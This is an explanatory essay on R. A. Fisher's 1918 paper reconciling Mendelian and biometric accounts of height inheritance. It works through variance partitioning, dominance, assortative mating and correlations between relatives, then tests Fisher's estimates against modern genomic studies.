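Pearson's prediction of 1/3 depended on segregation and on several assumptions that Mendel's theory did not require: complete dominance, equally common alleles, random mating and no environmental variation. The measurements showed that at least one of these, segregation included, was wrong for human height, but they could not show that it was segregation.

More than one of the auxiliary assumptions could have been responsible. If dominance is complete and the recessive allele makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene, the correlation between parent and child is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 when q is 0.5, 0.46 when q is 0.85, and 0.09 when q is 0.1. Complete dominance was therefore compatible with Pearson's average figure if recessive alleles were usually much more common than dominant ones, though nobody had evidence that they were.

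In the 1909 manuscript, Pearson dropped the assumption of equally common alleles and allowed a randomly mating population to start with any proportions of the three types. In his preface to Moran and Smith's commentary, Lionel Penrose credits Pearson with explaining the observed correlations that year. That credit is generous if it means Pearson had found the cause of the resemblance in height, because a formula with an adjustable frequency can fit many different correlations.

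The assumption of random mating was certainly false. With a correlation of 0.28 between husbands' and wives' heights, a father 10 cm taller than the average man has a wife who is, on average, 2.8 cm taller than the average woman. Their children inherit height from both parents, so one generation of such mating raises the correlation between father and child by 28%, from 0.33 to about 0.43. It rises a little more if the pattern continues. This accounts for most of the difference between 0.33 and Pearson's average of 0.46, but a smaller share of the difference for stature, where the correlation was 0.51.

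The correlation between parent and child could not show which of these corrections was right. Later evidence suggests that the main mistake for height was assuming complete dominance, because Hill reports that dominance and other departures from simple addition contribute little to variation in height. Yule therefore dropped the right assumption, even though he had no direct evidence about the factors for height.

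But the close match between his 1/2 and Pearson's 0.51 is partly luck. If heredity without dominance accounts for 80% of the variance in height, the correlation between parent and child falls from 0.50 to 0.40 under random mating. Assortative mating of the strength Pearson measured then multiplies it by 1.28, raising it to 0.51.

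## Fisher's 1918 reconciliation, step by step

Pearson and Yule had both worked with a special case, in which the two alleles of every factor are equally common and people mate at random. Fisher's 1918 paper dropped these restrictions. It allowed each factor to have an effect of any size, any degree of dominance and alleles in any proportion, and it allowed spouses to resemble each other. Fisher then used Pearson's measured correlations to estimate how much of the variation in height came from each cause.

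### Variance and the differences between brothers

Suppose one cause alone would give people's heights a standard deviation of 3 cm, and a second, independent cause alone would give them a standard deviation of 4 cm. Together they give a standard deviation of 5 cm, not 7. The squares add (9 + 16 = 25) because the product of two independent deviations averages zero. Fisher named the squared standard deviation the variance. Since variances add, he could express each cause's share of a population's variance as a percentage. Moran and Smith point out that this works only if the causes' effects add rather than, say, multiply.

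These percentages describe differences between people. If one cause accounts for 60% of the variance in height, that does not mean it accounts for 60% of anyone's height. Fisher warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" for this reason.

Fisher first calculated how much of the variance ancestors' heights could explain. If the correlation between father and son is r, sons whose fathers are all the same height have 1 − r² times the variance of sons in general. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for a quarter of the variance. The mother's height adds less than another quarter, because spouses resemble each other and the father's height already accounts for some of her contribution. Using correlations of 0.5066 between parent and child and 0.2804 between spouses, Fisher calculated that the two parents' heights account for 40.1% of the variance in their children's. Moran and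 Smith got 39.6%, but *Errata in Moran and Smith's (1966) Commentary on R. A. Fisher's Paper* (2013) corrects their formula and gets Fisher's figure.

Brothers share all their ancestors, so ancestry cannot explain why they differ. The average squared difference between two brothers is twice the variance within a family. It is also 2V(1 − r), where V is the variance of the whole population and r is now the correlation between brothers. The variance within families is therefore a fraction 1 − r of the total, or 46% when r is 0.54.

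Galton's table contained the same scatter among children of the same parents, and neither he nor Pearson could say where it came from. Fisher proposed that it came from segregation, because parents who are heterozygous for many factors pass a different selection of alleles to each child. He did not think environment could explain the scatter, because Galton's identical twins differed much less than ordinary siblings do. This argument is reasonable for differences within a family, since ordinary siblings also grow up together, but it cannot show how much of siblings' resemblance comes from sharing a home.

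Fisher also had to show that many factors would give heights the bell-shaped normal curve. He compared the distribution the factors produce with the normal curve, using the average third and fourth powers of people's deviations from the mean. These measure how lopsided a curve is and how much of it lies far from the middle. The discrepancies shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of factors. For example, if the factors are equal, without dominance, and have equally common alleles, the fourth-power measure is 3 − 1/n, compared with 3 for a normal curve. It is 2.9 with ten factors and 2.99 with a hundred. The distribution is also close to normal when many factors differ in size, as long as no single one contributes much of the variance.

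### Splitting the variance of one factor

The central step in the paper concerns a single factor with two alleles, A₁ and A₂. The trait value, measured from the midpoint between the two homozygotes, is a for A₁A₁ people, −a for A₂A₂ people, and d for heterozygotes. If d is zero, there is no dominance, and if d equals a, A₁ is completely dominant.

With dominance, replacing an A₂ allele with an A₁ can have a different effect on height depending on whether a person starts with one or two copies of A₂. A parent passes on single alleles rather than pairs, so Fisher wanted to know how much of each person's value could be attributed to single alleles. He fitted a straight line to the values of the three genotypes against their number of A₁ alleles, choosing the line with the smallest mean squared error across the population, so that common genotypes counted for more than rare ones.

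In Yule's example of this, dominance is complete, the alleles are equally common, and a segment measures 0, 4 or 4 cm depending on the genotype.

| Copies of A₁ | Share of population | Actual value (cm) | Value on the line (cm) | Gap (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The average is 3 cm and the total variance is 3 cm². The values on the line have a variance of 2 cm², the additive variance (VA). The gaps have a variance of 1 cm², the dominance variance (VD). The two add up to the total because the gaps are uncorrelated with the values on the line.

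In general, if p is the frequency of A₁ and q that of A₂, the line rises by a + d(q − p) for each copy of A₁. The variances under random mating are

VA = 2pq[a + d(q − p)]²

VD = (2pqd)²

Fisher called the values on the line "representative" values and the gaps "dominance deviations". He wrote τ² for the sum of VA over all factors and ε² for the sum of VD.

The slope, and therefore VA, depends on how common the alleles are as well as on how the factor works in the body. Suppose A₂ makes up only 10% of the alleles in the example, instead of half. Nearly all copies of A₂ are then in heterozygotes, where they have no visible effect, and just 18% of the factor's variance is additive. If A₂ makes up 90%, the additive share is 95%. Dominance is complete in both cases. A large additive variance therefore means that counting alleles predicts the trait well in this population. It is not evidence that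 alleles combine without dominance. Geneticists still count alleles in this way. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* describes this regression as the basis of genome-wide association studies, which search people's DNA for variants that affect a trait.

### The correlations between relatives

For any one factor, a person's deviation from the average is the effect of one allele, plus the effect of the other, plus the dominance deviation of the pair. A child receives one of the two alleles from this parent and the other from the parent's partner. The dominance deviation belongs to the pair, and segregation breaks up the pair. Under random mating, the parent and child therefore have only the effect of one allele in common. The two alleles contribute equally to the additive variance, so the shared part has a variance of VA/2. Adding up all the factors and dividing by the total variance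 V gives

parent–child correlation = VA / 2V

In the example, VA is 2 and V is 3, so the correlation is Pearson's 1/3. If there is no dominance and no environmental variation, VA equals V and the correlation is Yule's 1/2.

Fisher took a longer route, beginning with parents of a given height. He worked out how much more common each genotype would be among them than in the population, assumed they mated at random, and averaged their children's heights. He ignored terms that are negligible when there are many factors, but Moran and Smith prove that the covariance he obtained is exact.

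Siblings can share more than one allele. They have an even chance of getting the same copy from their father and an even chance of getting the same copy from their mother. Both copies match a quarter of the time, one matches half the time, and neither matches a quarter of the time. If both match, the siblings have the same pair, so they also have the same dominance deviation and share the whole of VA + VD. If one matches, they share VA/2, as a parent and child do. On average they share ¼(VA + VD) + ½(VA/2), which gives

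sibling correlation = (VA/2 + VD/4) / V

Moran and Smith note that this is the quickest derivation. Fisher instead tabulated every combination of genotypes that two brothers could have. In the example, the formula gives 5/12, the same value Pearson calculated.

Charlesworth and Edwards list the corresponding formulas for other relatives. The last column here applies them to the example.

| Relatives | Additive variance shared | Dominance variance shared | Correlation if VA = 2, VD = 1, V = 3 |
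|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 1/4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Uncle or aunt and nephew or niece | 1/4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Double first cousins | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.19 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 0 | 0.08 |

Double first cousins are the children of two siblings who married two siblings from another family. They can inherit matching alleles through both parents, so dominance adds slightly to their resemblance.

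Fisher then showed that the formulas still held when a factor had more than two alleles. He also argued that they held when parents tended to pass on the alleles of two factors together, which he called coupling and geneticists now call linkage. Moran and Smith consider this argument incomplete. *Errata in Moran and Smith's (1966) Commentary on R. A. Fisher's Paper* finds it unclear, but adds that other methods seem to confirm the conclusion.

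Epistasis was harder to handle. Two factors with two alleles each give nine combinations, and addition may not predict all nine values. Fisher fitted the best additive values and found that four independent quantities were left over, more than the existing data could determine. He left epistasis out of his numerical estimates. Additive variance contributes half as much to the resemblance between uncle and nephew as to that between parent and child, but epistasis contributes only a quarter as much, so researchers might have detected it with better data on distant relatives.

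### Why siblings can separate dominance from environment

Sibling correlations can separate dominance from environment, which Yule claimed correlations could never do. They differ between the two populations that looked identical under his formula.

| | Complete dominance, no environmental variation | No dominance, some environmental variation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive variance | 2 | 2 |
| Dominance variance | 1 | 0 |
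| Environmental variance | 0 | 1 |
| Parent–child correlation | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Grandparent–grandchild correlation | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sibling correlation | 5/12 | 1/3 |

Without dominance or environmental variation, the parent-child and sibling correlations would both be 1/2. Environmental variation that affects each person separately lowers both equally, here to 1/3. Dominance lowers the sibling correlation only half as much as the parent-child correlation, which Fisher called a "remarkable exception" to Yule's rule. This ratio holds for any number of factors, with any mixture of effects, degrees of dominance and allele frequencies.

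Under random mating, the correlation between siblings exceeds the correlation between parent and child by VD/4V, where VD is the dominance variance and V is the total variance. Four times this difference is therefore dominance's share of the variance. Twice the parent-child correlation is the additive share, and the rest is environmental.

Multiplying by four also magnifies any error. If siblings are more alike because they grew up in the same home, as Weinberg had suggested for relatives in general, the extra resemblance will look like dominance. A shared home that accounts for 1% of the variance will appear as a dominance variance of 4%.

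The figures for height raise a more immediate problem. If mating were random, the correlations of 0.5066 and 0.5433 would give an additive share of 101% and a dominance share of 15%, or 116% in all. That total is impossible, so Fisher had to allow for the resemblance between husbands and wives.

### Assortative mating

When tall people tend to marry tall people, a child who gets an allele for greater height from one parent is slightly more likely to get such alleles from the other. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* summarises Fisher's finding that the mother's and father's genetic contributions become correlated, which increases the genetic variance.

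The correlation between any two alleles can be tiny and still matter, because there are so many pairs. For example, a person has 200 alleles at 100 factors, which make almost 20,000 pairs. If the factors have equal effects, an average correlation of only 0.0014 between pairs raises the additive variance by 28%.

To see how assortative mating affects the correlations, let m be the correlation between spouses' heights, and let h² be the share of the total variance in height that comes from additive values after assortative mating has had its full effect. Fisher first assumed that people match on height itself. He could then follow a group of fathers who are t centimetres taller than average.

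- The fathers' additive values average h²t above the mean. The rest of their extra height comes from dominance or environment, and they do not pass it on.
- Their wives are mt taller than the average woman, with additive values that average h²mt above the mean.
- Their children's heights average halfway between the parents' additive values, or h²t(1 + m)/2 above the mean.

The parent–child correlation is therefore h²(1 + m)/2. For it to be 0.5066 when m is 0.2804, h² must be 0.791. The correlation between spouses' additive values, which we can call g, is h²m, or 0.222. (Fisher's symbols for h² and g were c₁c₂ and A.)

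The additive variance does not keep growing for ever. Call its eventual value W. The average of two parents' additive values has a variance of W(1 + g)/2, and segregation then adds VA/2, where VA is the additive variance the same alleles would have under random mating. Assortative mating hardly changes the amount added by segregation, because with many factors it hardly changes the number of heterozygotes. The variance settles when

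W = W(1 + g)/2 + VA/2, so that W = VA/(1 − g)

When g is 0.222, W is about 28.5% larger than VA. The balance is similar in Galton's height data, but here segregation causes the scatter within families.

### The law of ancestral heredity

The same method works for later generations. The additive values of the tall fathers' children average h²t(1 + m)/2 above the mean, and those of the children's spouses average g times as much. The grandchildren's average is therefore (1 + g)/2 times the children's. Each further generation multiplies the correlation by the same factor, which is 0.611 for stature. This gives correlations of 0.507 with a parent, 0.310 with a grandparent and 0.189 with a great-grandparent.

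Pearson's law of ancestral heredity also relied on correlations that fall by a constant factor with each generation. Fisher called the law "a necessary consequence of the factorial mode of inheritance". His figures for stature imply that the best forecast from a complete pedigree would weight the parents' average deviation by about 0.64, the grandparents' by about 0.23 and the great-grandparents' by about 0.08. The full series of weights adds up to 1, as does Galton's series of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

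So the law survives as a way of forecasting, but with different constants and with Yule's explanation, in which remoter ancestors are only evidence of what the parents carry. For stature, they are not even very useful evidence. The parents' heights account for 40% of the variance among children, and adding the heights of every earlier ancestor would raise this to only about 42%. (The siblings' figure of 54% is higher because siblings share whatever their parents carry, including alleles that no ancestor's height would reveal.)

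Fisher had no correlations between grandparents' and grandchildren's heights to test the series against. Instead, he compared his factors of 0.611 for stature, 0.575 for arm span and 0.569 for the forearm with two observed ratios between successive ancestral correlations, 0.617 for human eye colour and 0.660 for coat colour in horses. He thought the figures agreed "very satisfactorily". But these are different traits, and he did not know how closely mates resembled each other in eye or coat colour, so the comparison is weak evidence for his account of height.

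### The figures for stature

For his estimates, Fisher used the family measurements that Pearson and Lee had published in 1903, averaged over the sexes.

| Correlation | Stature | Arm span | Forearm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband and wife | 0.2804 | 0.1989 | 0.1977 | 0.030 |
| Parent and child | 0.5066 | 0.4541 | 0.4180 | 0.012 |
| Siblings | 0.5433 | 0.5351 | 0.4619 | 0.016 |

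The spouse and parent–child correlations for stature had already given an additive share of 79%. Of this, 62 percentage points would exist under random mating, and assortative mating adds the other 17. The remaining 21% of the variance could come from dominance, the environment or both.

The sibling correlation helps decide between them. Half of the 62%, or 31% of the total variance, lies within families because of segregation. If the remaining 21% is dominance variance, three-quarters of that also lies within families, and the sibling correlation should be 0.536. If the 21% comes from environmental effects that siblings do not share, all of it lies within families, and the correlation should be 0.483. The observed value of 0.543 is close to the first prediction and about three standard errors from the second.

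Fisher therefore divided the variance in stature as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Additive effects of alleles | 62% |
| Dominance | 21% |
| Assortative mating | 17% |
| Causes that are not heritable | 0% |

The zero in the last row was partly an assumption. When Fisher estimated the total genetic share from the data, he got 103% for stature, 116% for arm span and 96% for the forearm, each with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Because the average exceeded 100%, he took the true share to be 100% and attributed the whole remainder to dominance. He judged it "very unlikely" that as much as 5% of the variance came from non-heritable causes.

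This is too confident for stature alone, because a genetic share of 95% is only a little more than one standard error below the estimate of 103%. Averaging the three traits makes the estimate more precise, but the measurements come from the same families and are correlated, so they are not independent tests. Moran and Smith were also unsure what Fisher meant by "standard error" and suspected that he had treated the three traits as repeated estimates of one true value. His figure looks reasonable, however, as an ordinary standard error for a single trait, since the formula multiplies the sibling correlation by four and therefore multiplies its error of 0.016 by four as well.

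Fisher also calculated the dominance variance as a fraction of VA + VD, which he called the dominance ratio. It was 0.25 for stature, 0.27 for arm span and 0.34 for the forearm, with a standard error of 0.045. Complete dominance with equally common alleles would give one-third, as in Pearson's model. Even 0.25 is high, because with equally common alleles the heterozygote would have to be about four-fifths of the way from the midpoint between the homozygotes to the dominant homozygote. Complete dominance could also give such a ratio if the alleles were unequally common, so Fisher saw no reason to think dominance was incomplete.

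Yule had answered Pearson by giving up dominance, but Fisher kept most of it and relied on assortative mating to raise the predicted correlations to the measured values. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains that Fisher considered a dominance ratio of about one-third a general feature of measured traits and wrote his 1922 paper to find out why it was so high.

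### Arm span and the choice of partners

Arm span did not fit, because its genetic share came out at 116%, which is impossible. If we hold the share at 100%, the predicted sibling correlation is 0.496, but the observed correlation is 0.535. The difference of 0.039 is more than twice its standard error of 0.018. Fisher considered epistasis and the small terms he had dropped by assuming very many factors as explanations, but he thought it more likely that he had misunderstood why spouses resemble each other.

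People may notice a partner's height, but they are unlikely to choose a partner for their arm span. Pearson and Lee had estimated that spouses had similar arm spans almost entirely because they were similar in other measurements. They had also suggested that couples with similar heredity might have more children. In either case, spouses could resemble each other more in their alleles than in the measured trait, because dominance and environment would partly hide the genetic resemblance.

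Fisher therefore tried assuming that the association was between spouses' additive values. The additive values of the tall fathers' wives then average mt above the mean, not h²mt, and the parent–child correlation becomes (h² + m)/2. He also tried a mixture, using Pearson and Lee's estimates of how much spouses select each other directly for each trait.

| Assumed reason for spouses' resemblance | Genetic share, stature | Genetic share, arm span | Genetic share, forearm |
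|---|---|---|---|
| They match on the measured trait | 103% | 116% | 96% |
| They match on additive values | 88% | 103% | 81% |
| A mixture of both | 101% | 104% | 89% |

The second assumption brings the heritable share of the variance in arm span within one standard error of 100%, but it leaves 12% of the variance in stature and 19% in forearm length to non-heritable causes. With the mixture, the heritable share averages about 98% over the three traits, close to Fisher's original conclusion. However, that average depends on Pearson and Lee's estimates, which Fisher said were not final. He acknowledged that the results changed considerably with the explanation for spouses' resemblance, and hoped that better data on grandparents would settle the matter. The claim that less than 5% of the variance is not heritable is therefore much less secure than the formulas for relatives.

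### The assumptions behind the percentages

Fisher stated some of his assumptions openly, and Moran and Smith identify others that he made tacitly. The main ones are these.

- Many factors affect the trait, and each contributes only a small part of the variance.
- The effects of different factors add up, so epistasis is negligible.
- The population has settled into a steady state, with no selection changing the frequencies of the alleles.
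- The association between spouses follows one of the patterns Fisher analysed.
- None of the factors is sex-linked, meaning carried on a chromosome of which men and women have different numbers.
- The environment has the same effect on people of every genotype.
- Relatives' environments are uncorrelated, so siblings are no more alike for having grown up in the same home.

The last assumption is the least plausible, and the division between dominance and environment depends on it. Without dominance or a shared environment, siblings' heights would have a correlation of 0.483. The observed correlation is 0.06 higher, and if a shared home accounted for 6% of the variance in height, it would explain the whole difference. Dominance would then contribute nothing, and the environment would account for 21% of the variance.

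Fisher might have been more cautious given the data on cousins. His first model predicted a correlation of 0.18 between first cousins for stature. Ethel Elderton, who worked at Pearson's Eugenics Laboratory, had found an average of 0.336 for measured traits, which she reduced to 0.270 after allowing for special circumstances. Fisher replied that cousins could not inherit a closer resemblance than an uncle and nephew, whose correlation for eye colour was 0.265, and he asked for better measurements. He was right about inheritance, but similar living conditions in related families or a biased choice of families could raise the correlation between cousins.

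Pearson's correlations for height are compatible with Mendelian factors whether siblings' extra resemblance comes from dominance or from a shared home. Fisher could attribute nearly all of the variation to heredity if the cause is dominance, but about four-fifths if it is a shared home.

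## How Fisher's paper was received and how its assumptions were tested

Fisher finished his paper by June 1916 and sent it to the Royal Society of London. The Society chose a referee from each camp, Pearson for the biometricians and Bateson's collaborator Punnett for the Mendelians. In *Referee's report by Karl Pearson*, which the Society received on 4 July, Pearson (1916) advised against printing the paper in either of the Society's journals. Punnett (1916) gave the same advice in *Referee's report by Reginal Crundall Punnett*, which arrived nine days later.

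History of Information's *Ronald A. Fisher Founds Biometrical Genetics* quotes an account in which both referees felt unable to judge parts of the paper and expressed some reservations, but the Society did not reject it. White (2013), in *Peer reviewers rejected Fisher's paper that defined variance*, quotes Provine's version, in which the referees suggested that Fisher withdraw the paper. White thinks this amounted to a rejection. Both reports were unfavourable, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

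Punnett was not a mathematician, and parts of the paper are difficult even for mathematicians. But Provine thought that Pearson could follow Fisher's mathematics if anyone could, according to the discussion under White's article, and that he tended to dismiss Fisher's work without reading it carefully. Pearson may have felt less sure of the genetics, since he had doubted for more than a decade that Mendel's theory applied to traits like height.

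Fisher then sent the paper to the Royal Society of Edinburgh through the naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, and helped pay for its publication in 1918. His feud with Pearson dates from 1917. Slides from the Royal Statistical Society list Punnett and Yule among those who supported Fisher's election to the Royal Society of London in 1929, but Pearson did not support it.

White calls the refereeing of Fisher's paper one of the bigger mistakes of peer review, and says that geneticists who knew enough mathematics received the published paper very well. Tautz and colleagues describe how most experimenters kept working with single genes of large effect. Fisher's methods, meanwhile, became the basis of a separate field, quantitative genetics.

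### What the paper left to test

Fisher had shown that a Mendelian account could fit Pearson's correlations, which removed the main argument against it. But he had not identified any Mendelian factor for height or shown that the account was true.

The fit was also a weaker test than it looks. For each trait, Fisher had three correlations and needed all three to calculate the shares of the variance. He could then check only whether the shares fell between 0% and 100%, and his first attempt for arm span failed that check. Better evidence would have to come from other kinds of data.

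### Selection on very many factors

The number of factors does not affect the correlations between relatives, but it matters a great deal when a breeder selects. In the limiting case, which geneticists call the "infinitesimal model", a trait depends on a very large number of factors, each with a very small effect.

Suppose n factors affect a trait equally, without dominance, and the two alleles of each are equally common. Each copy of a favourable allele adds a to the trait. The standard deviation due to heredity is then a√(n/2). If selection raises the frequency of every favourable allele by x, the average rises by 2nax. To raise the average by one standard deviation, x must therefore be 1/(2√(2n)).

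| Factors | Frequency of each favourable allele afterwards | Additive variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 53.5% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 99.995% |

With one factor, selection uses up half the variance in moving the average by one standard deviation. With 10,000, it hardly changes the population's alleles at all, so the breeder can carry on for many generations. (The table leaves out a temporary loss of variance, which occurs because selection also creates associations between alleles of different factors.)

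The additive variance also predicts how fast a population responds to selection. If additive effects account for 40% of the variance and the selected parents are 10 units above average, their offspring should be 4 units above it. Charlesworth and Edwards connect this kind of prediction with a theorem Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, natural selection, by changing allele frequencies, raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the additive variance in fitness.

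Oil content in the Illinois maize experiment rose by more than 20 standard deviations, as the model would lead one to expect. Under the assumptions of the table, and with no environmental variation, n factors can raise the average by at most √(2n) standard deviations, so a rise of 20 requires at least 200 factors. Fewer are needed if the alleles for more oil were rare at first. If they made up only 10% of the total, 23 factors would be enough. New mutations may also have contributed. The experiment therefore rules out a handful of factors with equally common alleles, but it can't show whether there were dozens of factors or thousands.

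Tautz and colleagues cite similar experiments on the number of bristles in fruit flies and the body size of mice. They also cite genomic selection, in which breeders choose parents using DNA markers from across the whole genome. This method predicts breeding success better than testing for one or a few genes, which would be surprising if a few genes caused most of the variation. Its success is good evidence that many genes have small effects in crops and livestock, although breeders can't learn from it what any particular gene does.

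### Finding the factors for height

Researchers can't run selection experiments on people, but they can look for the factors in human DNA with genome-wide association studies, which apply Fisher's regression to one genetic variant at a time.

The early results looked poor. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a study of more than 180,000 people that found 180 places in the genome associated with height. Each explained at most 0.11% of the variance, and together they explained just over 10%. Studies of relatives put the heritable share at about 80%, and geneticists called the gap "missing heritability".

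Much larger samples closed a good part of the gap. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. These account for about 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry. If each variant explained an equal share of the variance, that share would be about 0.003%. For a variant with a frequency of one half, that is a little over half a millimetre of height per copy.

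With effects this small, false positives are a worry. Yengo and colleagues compared their estimated effects with estimates from 49,160 people in Estonia and found a correlation of 0.93. The variants also cluster near genes whose mutations cause skeletal growth disorders. Both results would be hard to explain if most of the associations were due to chance.

The variants explain only about 10–20% of the variance among people of other ancestries. Most participants had European ancestry, and many of the variants are probably only markers that tend to accompany the DNA differences that affect height. These markers can be less reliable in other populations, where allele frequencies also differ. The estimated effects were broadly similar across ancestries, so the lower figures do not mean that height has an entirely different genetic basis in each group.

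The 40% counts only variants that researchers have individually identified. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much all measured variants explain together. They used the genome sequences of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and included about 40 million variants. Their estimate for height was 71%, while the estimate based on relatives in the same database was 88%. The difference might come from very rare variants, long rearrangements of DNA that sequencing misses, or interactions that inflate the estimate based on relatives.

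Assortative mating still affects these calculations. Wainschtein and colleagues' second method gave an estimate of 86% for height, which fell to 70% once they allowed for assortative mating. Charlesworth and Edwards call Fisher's treatment of the subject the most intricate part of his paper and say it has held up.

Some factors do have large effects. In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) found 137 rare or uncommon variants for height beyond those already known. One of them changes height by nearly 4 cm per copy but explains less than 0.01% of the variance, because only about 1 in 7,000 chromosomes carries it. About three-quarters of the rare and uncommon variants that the team could recheck, for height and two other traits, showed at least some sign of an effect in a second sample. These additions have not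 much changed the overall account of how height is inherited. In *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height*, Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026) report a prediction accuracy of about 46% from a model that analyses tens of millions of variants together.

Fisher's assumption that many factors contribute to height, each with a small share of the variance, was therefore right. Researchers can now locate thousands of the contributing differences in the genome, which is evidence Fisher did not have.

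### Dominance or a shared home

Fisher's estimate of the additive share of the variance in stature has held up well, but his figures of 21% for dominance and zero for the environment have not.

One modern test of Fisher's account compares sibling pairs by how much DNA they share, which he could not measure. Brothers and sisters share half their DNA by descent on average, but some pairs share 40% and others 60%, depending on how their parents' alleles segregated. If segregation causes differences in height within families, as Fisher proposed, pairs who share more DNA should be closer in height. Growing up together makes all sibling pairs more alike, so it should not create a difference between pairs who share 40% and pairs who share 60%. Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006) developed this method in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing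 between Full Siblings* because earlier methods relied on expected sharing and on assumptions about families that were often impossible to test.

Kemper, Yengo and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs*, pooled results from about 100,000 sibling pairs and estimated that 66% of the variance in height is heritable, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Their estimate from close relatives of all kinds was 82%, with a standard error of 4 points. The estimates differ because only the second includes the variance that assortative mating adds.

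Fisher's equations connect the two. Kemper and colleagues inferred a correlation of 0.24 between mates' heights, so the correlation between mates' additive values is 0.24 × 0.82, or about 0.20. Removing the effect of assortative mating from the 82% leaves 0.82 × (1 − 0.20), which is 66%.

| Share of the variance in height | Fisher, 1918 | Kemper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects, including assortative mating | 79% | 82% |
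| Additive effects without assortative mating | 62% | 66% |
| Remainder | 21%, all attributed to dominance | 18% |

Fisher came impressively close with measurements from about a thousand families and no knowledge of DNA. He probably erred in how he treated the remainder.

*Detecting the dominance component of heritability in isolated and outbred human populations* lists seven estimates of dominance variance for height from different studies: 23%, 22%, 9%, 9%, 2% and two of zero. The highest are close to Fisher's, but some of the pedigree studies could not separate dominance from the effects of siblings' shared environment. Charlesworth and Edwards conclude that shared environments are probably the main reason for siblings' extra resemblance across measured traits.

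Siblings can be more alike than a parent and child because of dominance, since siblings can inherit the same pair of alleles, or because they usually grow up in the same home. With Kemper and colleagues' figures, additive effects alone would give siblings a correlation of about 0.49, but Pearson measured 0.54. A shared home could explain the difference by accounting for 5% of the variance, whereas dominance would have to account for about 20%.

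*Heritability of Cardiovascular and Personality Traits in 6,148 Sardinians* (2006) shows how much heritability estimates can depend on the choice of model. For five body measurements, allowing for dominance raised the average heritable share from 51% to 80%. But a model with a shared sibling environment made the same predictions for most pairs of relatives, so the researchers treated the two results as conservative and liberal estimates.

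*Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013) compared close and more distant relatives in Iceland. It divided the correlation for each kind of relative by the fraction of DNA they were expected to share. If only additive genetic effects mattered, the result should be the same for every kind. Across 17 traits, it averaged 0.35 for siblings but 0.2 for uncles or aunts with their nephews or nieces. Dominance and epistasis together could not explain the whole pattern, which suggests that shared environments were partly responsible. The standard errors were too large to determine how much each contributed.

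Researchers still disagree somewhat about dominance in general. *A Model of Compound Heterozygous, Loss-of-Function Alleles Is Broadly Consistent with Observations* contrasts studies of unrelated people, which find negligible dominance variance for most traits, with a study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins that found substantial non-additive variance. Its simulations suggest that both results could be correct under some models of how genes act. For height, though, a dominance share of 21% looks much too high and an environmental share of zero much too low.

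Fisher also had a political interest in how much of human variation was heritable. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, recount that he helped found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society as a student. In his third year he gave the society a talk called "Mendelism and Biometry", which anticipated the 1918 paper. He wanted talented people to have more children than the rest of the population, which could change later generations only if differences in talent were inherited. A finding that the environment played a negligible role would have suited this argument.

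The 1918 paper does not mention eugenics, and none of its formulas depends on it. But in his eugenic writing Fisher also gave too little weight to shared environments. He attributed differences between social classes largely to inherited ability, though a result about height could not show whether that was true. Bodmer and colleagues object that he ignored how far access to a good education depended on parents' wealth.

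### Whether the effects add up

Fisher left epistasis out of his estimates and assumed that the environment affects every genotype equally. For height, these assumptions work well enough to predict the resemblance between relatives, but very large samples reveal departures from them. *The limits of normal approximation for adult height* reports that, with data from hundreds of thousands of people, an additive model needs extra terms for interactions between sex, environment and genes. Researchers can instead keep the simple model by analysing the logarithm of height. On that scale, an allele adds a percentage to a person's height instead of a fixed number of millimetres.

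*Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* looked for interactions between nearby variants in 25 traits and found the most statistically significant evidence for height. The interactions may still be small, since even a very small effect can be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

As with dominance, a large additive variance cannot show that interactions between factors are unimportant in the body. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits* demonstrates this by dividing the variance in a different order. Fisher fitted the additive effects first and counted only the remainder as dominance or epistasis. When the researchers instead began with terms designed for recessive alleles, or for randomly chosen pairs of interacting variants, those terms could also explain a substantial part of the variance in height, and the estimates were even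 larger than the usual additive one. Fisher's division remains useful for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to selection, but it does not show how genes work together to affect height.

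## Whether the dispute ended in reconciliation, reduction or a Mendelian victory

Fisher's formulas for the correlations between relatives have held up, but historians and philosophers still disagree about what his 1918 paper did to the two older theories. Some think he reconciled them. Others think he derived one from the other, or that the Mendelians had already won. The answer affects how we judge the quarrel, because if the theories were compatible all along, the two sides spent more than a decade fighting over a misunderstanding.

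### A needless controversy

Fisher thought the two sides had been reconciled, and he called their dispute "one of the most needless controversies in the history of science". Provine, whose account most later historians start from, largely agreed. The last main chapter of *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics* presents population genetics as a synthesis of Mendelism, Darwinism and biometry, and Provine blamed personal hostility for delaying it by more than ten years. The philosopher David Hull, whom Nordmann quotes in *Darwinians at War* (1992), called the long haggling "an inexplicable embarrassment".

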